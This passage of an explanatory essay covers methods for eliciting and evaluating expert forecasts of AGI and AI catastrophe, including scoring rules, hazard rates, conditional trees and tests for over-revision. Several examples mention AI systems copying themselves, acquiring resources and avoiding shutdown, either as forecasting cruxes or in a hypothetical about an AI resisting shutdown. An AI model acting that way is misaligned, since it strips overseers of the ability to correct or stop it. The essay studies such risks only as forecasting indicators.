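When the proxy is a yes-or-no verdict with a known error rate, the organiser can correct the scores for the errors. Suppose a panel of judges gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time in either direction. A forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it didn't. The organiser gives a corrected score of (0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.8 = 0.04 if the judges say "yes", and (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 0.09) / 0.8 = 0.54 if they say "no". If the event happened, the average corrected score is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09, the same as if the organiser had known the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used this method, called surrogate scoring, for forecasts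 of whether published findings would replicate. The project estimated the error rates from the pattern of forecasts across many questions. Estimating them this way would be hard for AGI, because a panel that is wrong about one AGI question is probably wrong about the others in the same direction.

### The panelist who believes 30%

Both reciprocal and proxy scoring can penalise people for reporting an unusual opinion. Suppose a panelist believes a milestone has a 30% chance of happening by 2035, but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If the reciprocal prize is $1,000 × (1 − squared distance from that median), she expects to lose (0.3 − 0.1)² × $1,000 = $40 by reporting 30%, and nothing by reporting 10%. She therefore does best to report 10%, and the organiser never learns that she disagreed.

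This can happen to most of a panel at once. For example, 60% of the people in each group might privately believe the answer is 30%, while everyone thinks the others believe it is 10%. If they all report 10%, both medians are 10% and everyone receives the full prize. The published result would look like unanimous agreement on a number that most of the panel thinks is wrong.

Karger and colleagues reply that people also care about the truth. In their model, a forecaster reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. If her estimate is 30%, she expects others to answer 10%, and her own estimate gets a quarter of the weight, she reports 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15%. Her report reflects some of her disagreement, but readers can't recover the 30% without knowing the weights.

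Their stronger reply is that she shouldn't expect the other group to be wrong. If its members have excellent records, she has no good reason to think they are biased. She might have evidence that they lack, but large teams whose members share what they find would probably discover it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. She can then report what she believes, because she can expect the other group's median to reflect the article too.

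This argument works when the evidence is public, the teams are large and talk freely, and people who see the same evidence draw similar conclusions. It fits the pandemic questions better than questions about AGI. If a panelist's evidence is an unreleased model at her company, the other team may be unable to find it. One person's discovery also barely affects a team's median unless she persuades much of her team. People who disagree about AGI have often read the same papers and already know each other's views, so a panelist can predict with some confidence that the other group will disagree with her.

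Even in the pandemic study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered an anonymous questionnaire admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs. They said the difference was about 15% on average. Four forecasters had suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information that team lacked. Seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

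In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Tetlock and two colleagues still recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. An organiser can preserve dissenting views by first asking panelists for their own probability, which isn't scored, and then for a scored prediction of the other group's median. The two questions need very clear labels, because many LEAP respondents may have confused a share of votes with a probability. LEAP didn't use reciprocal scoring or similar methods to resolve questions in its first three surveys, but the institute is running experiments to choose one for later surveys.

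### Choosing a scheme

For a question that resolves in one year, such as next year's METR time horizon, the organiser should score forecasts against the actual outcome with a proper scoring rule, so that a forecaster's best answer doesn't depend on what anyone else reports. The organiser should pay in proportion to the score, or use a lottery, instead of giving one large prize to the winner.

For a question that resolves in ten years, a payment at the end is worth including, since $40 paid then is worth about $25 today at a discount rate of 5% a year. But most of the reward should come sooner. In the freelance software test described earlier, the organiser could pay for forecasts of how many of the 400 projects AI will complete in each of the next two years.

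The organiser could also score today's forecast for 2035 against the panel's forecast three years from now, when everyone has seen more test results. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) base a market on the same idea in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, where a better-informed forecast is used in place of the actual outcome. Their payment is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where p is the earlier forecast and q the better-informed one, and it is highest when p equals q. Scoring against a later forecast penalises dissent less than reciprocal scoring does. If a panelist believes 30%, her colleagues believe 10%, and she expects new results to bring them halfway to her view, she does best to report 20%.

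Some questions will never resolve cleanly, such as how many years an international pause on training larger models would delay AGI. For these, the organiser should pay panelists a flat fee for their private estimates and explanations, and add reciprocal scoring as a separate question if the evidence is mostly public. If the panelists' median private estimate is ten years but their median prediction of the other group's answer is four, they are misjudging one another, and the organiser should publish both figures. When an important minority may be hiding its views, as company staff might, the Bayesian truth serum is a better choice, provided respondents believe honest answers will earn them more.

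## Separating near-term from long-run expectations

A single date can be hard to interpret even when every panelist answers honestly. If the date by which a panel gives AGI a 50% chance moves a year earlier, its members may expect more from the next few models, or they may have changed their view of the whole century. An organiser can tell these apart by asking for the probability of the same event by several different dates. It also helps to ask panelists in advance how much a near-term event should change their long-range forecast.

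### From a curve to yearly chances

Bond investors have a similar problem. Suppose a one-year bond pays 4% and a two-year bond pays 5% a year. The 5% is an average over both years, so the rate for the second year alone, known as the forward rate, must be higher. It is 1.05² / 1.04 − 1, or about 6%.

A cumulative probability also combines near and distant years, and hazard rates separate them. For a period of n years, the hazard rate is

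> h = 1 − (S₂ / S₁)^(1/n)

where S₁ is the chance that the event still hasn't happened when the period starts, and S₂ is the chance that it still hasn't happened when the period ends.

LEAP's conditional dates, converted earlier to overall chances, imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. Counting from the end of 2026, the chance of no AGI falls from 100% to 80% over the first 13 years, so the hazard rate is 1 − 0.8^(1/13), or 1.7% a year.

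| Period | Chance of no AGI, start to end | Years | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2039 | 100% to 80% | 13 | 1.7% |
| 2040–2050 | 80% to 60% | 11 | 2.6% |
| 2051–2065 | 60% to 40% | 15 | 2.7% |
| 2066–2099 | 40% to 20% | 34 | 2.0% |

These answers imply that AGI is more likely to arrive in a typical year of the 2040s than in a typical year before 2040, provided it hasn't arrived already. LEAP's conditional dates would have been misleading because they assume that AGI arrives by 2100. They produce rates of 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.5% for the first three periods, and that assumption would push the rate to 100% just before 2100.

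Small errors in the curve cause larger errors in the hazard rates. If the figure for 2050 were 37% instead of 40%, the second rate would fall to 2.1% and the third would rise to 3.0%. The difference between 2.6% and 2.7% is therefore not meaningful, and even the drop to 2.0% is weak evidence of what experts think about the end of the century.

Disagreement among panelists can also distort the rates. Suppose half of a panel expects a constant hazard rate of 5% a year and the other half expects 1%. If the organiser averages their curves, the combined rate starts at 3% and falls to 2.2% after twenty years, even though no panelist expects a fall. This happens because the slower half accounts for most of the remaining chance of no AGI by then. The organiser should therefore calculate each person's hazard rates before summarising them.

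### Two shocks and one median

Suppose the experts expect a burst of investment to double the hazard rate in 2027 and 2028, after which the money runs out and the rate returns to its old path. The 50% date moves little more than a year, from 2057 to 2056. If they instead learn of a discovery that doubles the rate permanently, the date moves to 2044.

Someone who sees only the new median can't tell whether the experts expected a temporary or a permanent change. A permanent 5% rise in the hazard rate (from 1.7% to 1.8% in the first period) would move the median by the same amount as the two-year burst.

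| Hazard rate | AGI by 2028 | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 2057 |
| Doubled for two years | 6.6% | 23% | 42% | 61% | 2056 |
| Raised by 5% for good | 3.5% | 21% | 42% | 62% | 2056 |
| Doubled for good | 6.6% | 36% | 64% | 84% | 2044 |

The organiser needs both an early and a late figure. The chance by 2028 distinguishes the two-year burst from the small permanent rise. It is the same for both doublings, but the chance by 2039 differs between them.

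A usable early figure is hard to get because many people round to the nearest 5%, which turns both 3.4% and 6.6% into 5%. The organiser can ask for tenths of a percent, or ask about a longer early period, such as the five years to 2031. Fitted curves are too unreliable in the early years to supply the 2028 figure.

### What an indicator is worth, agreed in advance

Hazard rates only work if panelists forecast the same event at every forecast horizon. No formula converts a surprise in the METR time horizon into a new date for AGI, so panelists have to say how such a surprise would change their date, preferably before they know the METR result.

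Suppose a forecaster gives some outcome a 30% chance of happening by 2040. She gives a near-term indicator, such as an AI system passing a particular test by 2028, a 40% chance. She puts the outcome's chance at 45% if the indicator occurs and 20% if it doesn't. Her forecasts are consistent, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%.

If the system passes, the forecaster should raise her estimate to 45%. If she raises it to 60%, she has either learned something besides the pass or overreacted, and the organiser can ask her which. If 2028 ends without a pass, she should lower her estimate to 20%, even though nothing newsworthy will have happened. People easily forget this downward revision, and the forecasts of a panel that skips it will drift upward over time.

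She can also revise her forecast before the result is known. If early scores raise the chance of a pass from 40% to 70%, her forecast should rise to 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 20% = 37.5%. A pass would then raise it by only 7.5 more points, to 45%. Similarly, a product launch that everyone expected should barely change anyone's forecast.

The 45% is an average over all the ways the system might pass. An easy pass in early 2027 is stronger evidence than a narrow one in late 2028, so the organiser should ask about the two separately if the difference matters.

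Even an indicator this good removes little of her uncertainty. With a belief of 30%, she expects a logarithmic score of −0.3 ln(0.3) − 0.7 ln(0.7) = 0.611, where lower is better. Her expected score would be 0.688 after a pass, because 45% is closer to 50%, and 0.500 after a failure. The average is 0.4 × 0.688 + 0.6 × 0.500 = 0.575. Knowing the outcome itself would reduce her score to zero, so the indicator provides (0.611 − 0.575) / 0.611, or about 6%, of the information that knowing the outcome would.

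### Conditional trees

Organisers can use that percentage to rank indicators, and McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used it to look for good ones in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, with branches that show how each event would change the probability of a final outcome. Their final outcome was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

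The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then described events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Few experts have practice writing resolution criteria, so a separate team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions.

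Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings by five colleagues who tried to think like the experts, to choose most of the questions for careful forecasting. The filter worked poorly for the experts. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030, although the researchers had picked it at random from the bottom half.

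The researchers compared the interview questions with popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Based on the superforecasters' answers, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The most informative interview question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It provided 3.6% of the maximum information, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

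These are averages over seven or eight people, so one person with a strong opinion could decide a question's rank. All of the respondents thought extinction very unlikely, and for every question, at least one of them learned little or nothing. The advantage over platform questions is also less impressive than it sounds, because people don't usually write platform questions as indicators of something else.

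The experts' answers give less reason to hope that we can learn about the distant future soon. Their questions for 2030 provided 0.6% of the maximum information on average, while those for 2050 to 2070 provided 5.9%. Only four to six experts answered each question, but the difference remained when McCaslin and colleagues removed any one question or respondent. The difference also makes sense, because an event in 2060 can reflect thirty more years of developments than one in 2030.

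### Looking for the source of a disagreement

The same eight superforecasters had taken part in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to specify what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which involved 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. The two groups disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

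The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the stronger response to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Every two weeks the researchers turned about eleven of these ideas into questions, on which each participant spent ten minutes. After 33 questions, they had selected four to study in more depth, for about an hour each.

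The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, given invented names, who were chosen because the question's effect on their disagreement was typical.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Catastrophe, at present | If "yes" | If "no" |
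|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

They are now 22.7 points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The geometric mean of their odds gives "yes" a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement with logarithmic scores and put the reduction at 5.35%.

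The expected convergence comes entirely from the case where the answer is "no", which would make Yael worry less. Some sceptics would react much more strongly than Blake to a "yes". The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, after a "yes", but the median sceptic gave that answer only a 1% chance.

Little of the disagreement between Yael and Blake comes from what they expect by 2030. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities, and the same method works here. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% chance of a "yes" but kept her other views, her forecast would be 0.15 × 30.5 + 0.85 × 19.4 = 21.1%. Almost all of the gap would remain, because it depends on what they expect after 2030.

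Part of this result was unavoidable. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The search may also have missed better questions, but it did rule out some popular candidates. For example, whether the American economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group.

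For each group, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if superforecasters greatly raised their estimates of extinction risk, and the concerned group would learn most if several alignment researchers halved theirs. These questions scored well because trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason to change their minds, but the questions don't specify it.

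### What the near-term questions left unexplained

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

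The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, over the next thousand years. The median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. A constant hazard rate that adds up to 30% over a thousand years gives only 2.7% by 2100, so groups with similar thousand-year forecasts can still differ greatly about this century. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about timing, though the broader definition of a bad outcome explains some of the agreement.

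Timing explained only part of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they probably didn't disagree because of a misunderstanding.

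The lack of movement isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs, and about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Conditional answers that contradict one another

Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and people's answers are often inconsistent. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, an indicator a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the indicator occurs. The chance of both is then 0.2 × 10% = 2%, twice the 1% they gave for extinction overall. The chance of extinction if the indicator doesn't occur would have to be (1% − 2%) / 0.8 = −1.25%.

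McCaslin and colleagues' survey form checked for this error and prompted people to revise their answers. The researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still impossible at the end of the survey.

However, this check catches only impossible answers. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people what they would believe if a crux occurred, and calculated what they would believe if it didn't. The calculated figure always fits a person's other answers, even when the person would reject it. If the forecaster in the earlier example had said 60% instead of 45% for the outcome after a pass, the calculated figure after a failure would have been 10%, which she might not have agreed with.

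A safer procedure is to ask for all four numbers and show the forecaster any conflict between them. The organiser shouldn't quietly adjust one to make them agree, because any of the four could be wrong. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series based on the study, lets forecasters give their probability of extinction with and without each of four indicators.

As with LEAP's AGI dates, group medians for different questions can come from different people, so they may look contradictory even when every individual is consistent. One crux was whether superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.75% given a "yes" and 0.19% given a "no", both higher than the group's overall median of about 0.1%. No single person could consistently hold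 all three probabilities, so the organiser should check each person's answers for consistency rather than the medians.

People may also imagine different events when they answer the same conditional question. If the question assumes that an AI has resisted being shut down, a worried participant might picture it holding out against a government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless laboratory result that technically meets the criteria. Their forecasts would then differ even if they agreed about how dangerous each event would be. Asking participants to describe the event they have in mind would reveal whether they are imagining different ones.

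### When people aim for the indicator

An indicator can become less informative once people have a reason to make it happen. Suppose the test in the earlier example becomes famous and companies start training their models to pass it. The chance that a system will have the underlying ability is still 40%, but if none has it, there is now a 50% chance that one will pass anyway. The chance of a pass rises to 40 + 30 = 70%, and a pass now raises the outcome's probability to (0.4 × 45 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.7, or about 34%. A panelist who still moves to 45%, as agreed two years earlier, is overreacting by 11 points. The organiser should therefore ask for the conditional forecasts again after the incentives change but before the result is known.

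Events that anyone can easily bring about are poor indicators. One proposed crux was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models independently pursuing subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any larger goal. Both groups considered this tendency important to the risk from AI, yet the question had no value to the median person in either group. One concerned participant expected such a demonstration to be easy.

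Policymakers can make a similar mistake if they treat an indicator of risk as a cause of it. The median concerned participant gave catastrophe a 9% chance if there were an enforced international pause on AI research of at least six months, and about 22% if there weren't. That doesn't mean a pause would cut the risk by 13 points, because governments that managed to agree on one would probably be taking the danger seriously in other ways too, and most participants seem to have included such clues in their answers. To estimate the effect of the policy itself, an organiser has to ask a different question, such as how the risk would change if a pause began tomorrow and everything else stayed the same.

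Using several indicators that rely on different kinds of evidence can make them harder to game. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. Because the indicators tend to occur together, the organiser can't simply add up their effects. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as an unsolved problem from the adversarial collaboration, where nobody forecast combinations of cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues did ask their superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four indicators. Ten indicators would have 1,024 combinations, so a cluster has to stay small if people are to forecast every one.

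## Testing whether a revised forecast reflects news or noise

When a panel's date for AGI moves by two years, some of the change may come from the passage of time, different respondents or chance variation in answers. An organiser should remove as much of this as possible before asking what the panelists learned.

### Removing the passage of time

A forecaster who expects a constant hazard rate always expects the same remaining wait for a milestone. If her median date is two years away today and the milestone hasn't been reached a month from now, her median will still be two years away, so the date will have moved one month later.

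Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass a short list of tests. Between copies of the question from August 31, 2025 and July 26, 2026, the median moved about 16 months later. Almost 11 months passed between those copies, so about 11 of the 16 months could be drift from the passage of time, and the full shift may overstate how much confidence forecasters lost in AI progress.

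How much of it really is drift depends on the shape of the forecasters' curve. Each month without the event removes some probability from the near end of the curve, and the median has to move far enough to balance this. For small steps:

> months of drift per month = hazard rate now / hazard rate at the median date

If forecasters expected the hazard rate to be twice as high at the median date as it is now, the median would drift by only half a month per month, which would account for about 5 of the 16 months. If they expected it to be half as high, drift alone would move the median by almost 22 months, and a move of only 16 would mean that they had become more optimistic about AI. The organiser can measure the drift directly by taking the August 2025 curve, deleting the probability assigned to dates before July 2026, rescaling the rest to 100% and comparing the resulting median with the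 new one.

At a constant hazard rate, the probability of AGI by a fixed date falls with each year that passes without it. If the rate is 3% a year, the chance of AGI within 15 years is 37%. After a year without AGI, the chance of it arriving by the same date is 35%.

The date by which AI Impacts survey respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved earlier in each round. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in the next three.

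| Rounds | Date moved earlier by | Time between rounds | Wait became shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 12 years | 1 year | 13 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| 2016 to 2024 | 19 years | 8 years | 27 years |

The last column correctly measures the change in outlook if respondents expected a constant hazard rate, and the second column does if they saw no chance of HLMI arriving between the rounds. Most of them probably expected a low hazard rate that would rise later, which puts the change somewhere between the two figures. The choice of column makes a large difference for 2016 to 2022, when the outlook shortened by anywhere from two to eight years, but hardly any for the later rounds.

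### Keeping the people and the wording fixed

AI Impacts barely changed its HLMI question over these eight years, but it surveyed different people each time, and in 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. If authors at the original two venues had still said 2059 in 2023, and an equal number from the four new venues had said 2035, the average would have been 2047 without anyone changing their mind. A gap that large between venues is unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for a few of the 12 years. Comparing only authors from the original venues would remove this effect, although most of them would still be different people in each survey.

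LEAP can follow the same people. In the summer of 2025, in its first survey (Wave 1), it asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person. LEAP repeated the question about nine months later, in Wave 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

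| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Changes in who responded can't explain these differences. Most individual forecasts moved little, with 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters staying within one level of their first answer. Another 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% lowered them by more than one.

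The last two figures represent about 40 and 29 people. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five, so the large moves alone are weak evidence of a shift. The averages are better evidence because they use everyone's answers. If individual changes follow a bell curve and 26% of them fall outside one level in either direction, their standard deviation is about 0.9. LEAP has 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts, and the standard error of the experts' average change is at most 0.9 / √204, or about 0.06. Their average rose by 0.20, about three times that, so sampling chance is an unlikely explanation.

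However, the standard error doesn't account for errors that panelists share. If a product launch had lifted everyone's mood in the week of the second survey, that mood would have looked like a change of opinion in a matched comparison. People who stay on a panel for nine months may also follow AI more closely than those who leave.

An organiser can measure part of the noise by asking a random tenth of the panel the same question again two weeks later, when little has happened. If the two-week changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 levels and the nine-month changes had one of 0.9, noise would account for 0.7² / 0.9², or about 60%, of the variance in the nine-month changes. LEAP's published results don't include such a check, so nobody knows how many of the people who moved by more than one level had actually changed their minds.

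### Changing one's mind too often

Nobody can say exactly how far a new benchmark result should move a forecast for 2040. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that we can still test whether people change their minds too much, even if we don't know what they learned. The test is based on the idea that people who learn something should, on average, become more certain.

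One measure of a forecaster's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability they assign. This is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in that probability. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The earlier example of two coin tosses shows why. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, the forecaster moves to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, so total movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, she moves to 0% and stays there, so total movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

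Suppose a panelist's forecast of AGI by 2040 goes from 30% to 45%, back to 30%, up to 50% and down to 35%.

> movement = 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.1075
>
> fall in uncertainty = (0.30 × 0.70) − (0.35 × 0.65) = −0.0175

The forecaster has revised her forecast four times and is less certain than when she started. The movement in her forecasts exceeds the reduction in her uncertainty, which is negative here, by 0.125, and this looks like over-reaction.

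But the two quantities only have to be equal on average. In the coin example, a forecaster who makes no mistakes has too much movement whenever the first toss is heads. A single series can rule out bad luck only if its movement is very large. For someone who starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives at most a 5% chance that a correct forecaster's movement will exceed about 2.5 by the time the question resolves. This panelist would need more than 90 revisions of similar size to reach that level.

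Too little movement is even weaker evidence. If a forecaster lowers her forecast from 30% to 0% in fifteen two-point steps, her movement is 0.006, while her uncertainty falls by 0.21. She may still be right every time, if each year without AGI makes AGI by 2040 slightly less likely.

The test therefore needs many series. The organiser calculates the excess movement in each one and checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when the total movement across all series is at least 3, which would take 28 series like the one above. They applied it to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to have forecasts that moved a lot on others. An organiser could use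 short-range questions to identify these people and be more sceptical when they revise their AGI dates.

This test is especially useful for long-range forecasting because it works before anyone knows the outcome, but it needs independent series of forecasts. If 300 panelists answer the same question and a new model impresses them all, their forecasts move together, and the organiser learns about only one reaction to one event. Combining different questions over several years would help more than adding panelists.

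The test also misses some errors. The excess movement in a single revision equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), where p is the old probability and p′ the new one. This is zero whenever p is 50%, so someone who always moves from 50% to 75% would pass. Other tests are better at detecting persistent drift toward one answer.

Dates are harder to test than probabilities. A series of expected dates alone can't show that a forecaster revises too much, because someone who considers a very wide range of dates possible could reasonably make large revisions, so the organiser also has to ask for the spread. The expected movement in the mean date, measured as the sum of squared revisions, should equal the expected fall in the variance. Suppose a forecaster's mean date moves from 2045 to 2040 and back, a movement of 5² + 5² = 50. If her standard deviation was 15 years at the start, her variance should fall on average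 from 225 to about 175, which gives a new standard deviation of 13.2 years. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty about coding automation would fall over the next year, it gave a similar answer. It said the uncertainty should fall on average "or else we're messing something up", but could rise if AI looked further away, because the probability would then spread over more years.

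Excess movement can also depend on the kind of news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) suggests sorting revisions by something known in advance to track how informative the news was. For an AI panel, the organiser could compare months with an important new measurement, such as a METR update, with months that had only product announcements. If the panel reacts as the paper's title describes, the excess movement will be in the months with only product announcements, and the panel will underreact to the measurements.

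### Comparing revisions with later errors

Once some questions have resolved, the organiser can check directly whether revisions were the right size. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced a widely used version of this test in 2015. It fits a straight line to many pairs of revisions and errors:

> error = a + b × revision

The error is the outcome minus the latest forecast, and the revision is the latest forecast minus the previous one. If a panel raises its forecast of next year's METR time horizon from 4 hours to 6 and the outcome is 7, the revision is +2 hours and the error is +1 hour.

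If b is above zero, people revise too little. With a b of 0.5, someone who raised a forecast by 10 points should have raised it by 15. If b is below zero, they revise too much, and with a b of −0.3 the right increase would have been 7 points.

If someone's answers vary randomly around a fixed belief, so that revisions are pure noise, b is −0.5. When the answer rises, the old one tends to have been too low and the new one tends to be too high. On average, the new answer is too high by half of the rise, so the later error offsets half of the revision.

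A panel's average forecast can move too little even when its individual members overreact. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was positive for professional forecasters' average inflation forecast. In 2020, Pedro Bordalo and colleagues looked at forecasts of many economic indicators and found that b was mostly negative for individuals but mostly positive for the group average.

For example, suppose each panelist finds a separate piece of evidence about how far a forecast should move. Each piece equals the right answer plus an independent error, and the right answer and the error have the same variance. A sensible panelist will move her forecast by half the amount her evidence suggests. But the errors cancel across a large panel, so the average of the evidence is almost exactly right, and the panel's forecast should move by that full average.

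| Share of the suggested change each panelist makes | b for individuals | b for the panel average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 50% (correct for an individual) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | −0.29 | 0.43 |

In the last row, every panelist over-reacts, but the panel average still moves too little. The average also moved too little for the two experts who each went from 50% to 80% after separate discoveries. Their average was 80%, but the two discoveries together justified 94%.

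When all panelists rely on the same evidence, b is the same for individuals and for the panel average. If they all read one misleading article, for example, averaging doesn't cancel their errors. Panelists who forecast AI probably share most of their evidence, so the organiser should calculate b both ways. If both values are negative, panelists are probably over-reacting to the same news.

For a forecast about 2050, the organiser can use the next revision in place of the error. A forecaster who expects to lower her forecast next month should lower it now, so once the organiser has removed the drift caused by time, one revision shouldn't predict the next. Augenblick and Rabin expect this test to be more powerful than theirs when people over-react and then correct themselves in the following period. The panelist whose forecast went from 30% to 45% and back may have done this, because each of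 her revisions reversed the one before.

### Smoothing and its cost

An organiser who can't tell which revisions are noise can still reduce the effect of noise by smoothing the series. Each year, the smoothed date moves only part of the way toward the latest survey result. The right fraction depends on how noisy the surveys are and how much the evidence usually changes in a year.

Suppose noise in the panel's date has a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of two years, and the date that the evidence justifies changes with a variance of 1 per year. After several surveys, the smoothed date will have a variance of about 1.56 around the justified date. Another year of events adds 1, so the variance before the next survey is 2.56. The weight on the new survey is then

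> 2.56 / (2.56 + 4) = 0.39

If the survey gives a date three years earlier than the smoothed one, the smoothed date moves earlier by 0.39 × 3, or about 1.2 years. The new survey also reduces the variance to 2.56 × (1 − 0.39) = 1.56, so the same weight applies the next year.

The organiser can estimate the noise partly from the two-week repeats, though these won't detect moods that last for months. The organiser can then use past revisions to estimate the variance of real change. In this example, the variance of the revisions should be 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, because each revision includes one year of real change and the noise from two surveys.

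Smoothing assumes that real changes are as likely to go in one direction as the other. It fails when progress speeds up for several years, such as when the evidence justifies moving the forecast date three years earlier every year, even if the surveys capture this without any noise.

| Year | Survey date | Smoothed date | Smoothed date too late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2050 | 2050.0 | 0 years |
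| 1 | 2047 | 2048.8 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 2044 | 2046.9 | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 2041 | 2044.6 | 3.6 years |
| 4 | 2038 | 2042.0 | 4.0 years |

If this continued, the lag would grow to about 4.7 years. Every survey comes in earlier than the smoothed date, which is a warning sign. Four surprises in a row in the same direction would happen by chance only one time in eight, so by year 4 the organiser should suspect a trend. Adding a trend to the model would let the smoothed date catch up, but two noisy surveys in a row could then look like a trend.

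In the title of their November review of model capabilities, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". New results deserve more weight when capabilities are improving rapidly, but less when they are poorly measured. If the noise variance in the example rose from 4 to 9, the same three-year surprise would move the smoothed date by only 0.8 years.

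### Four updates from the AI Futures Project

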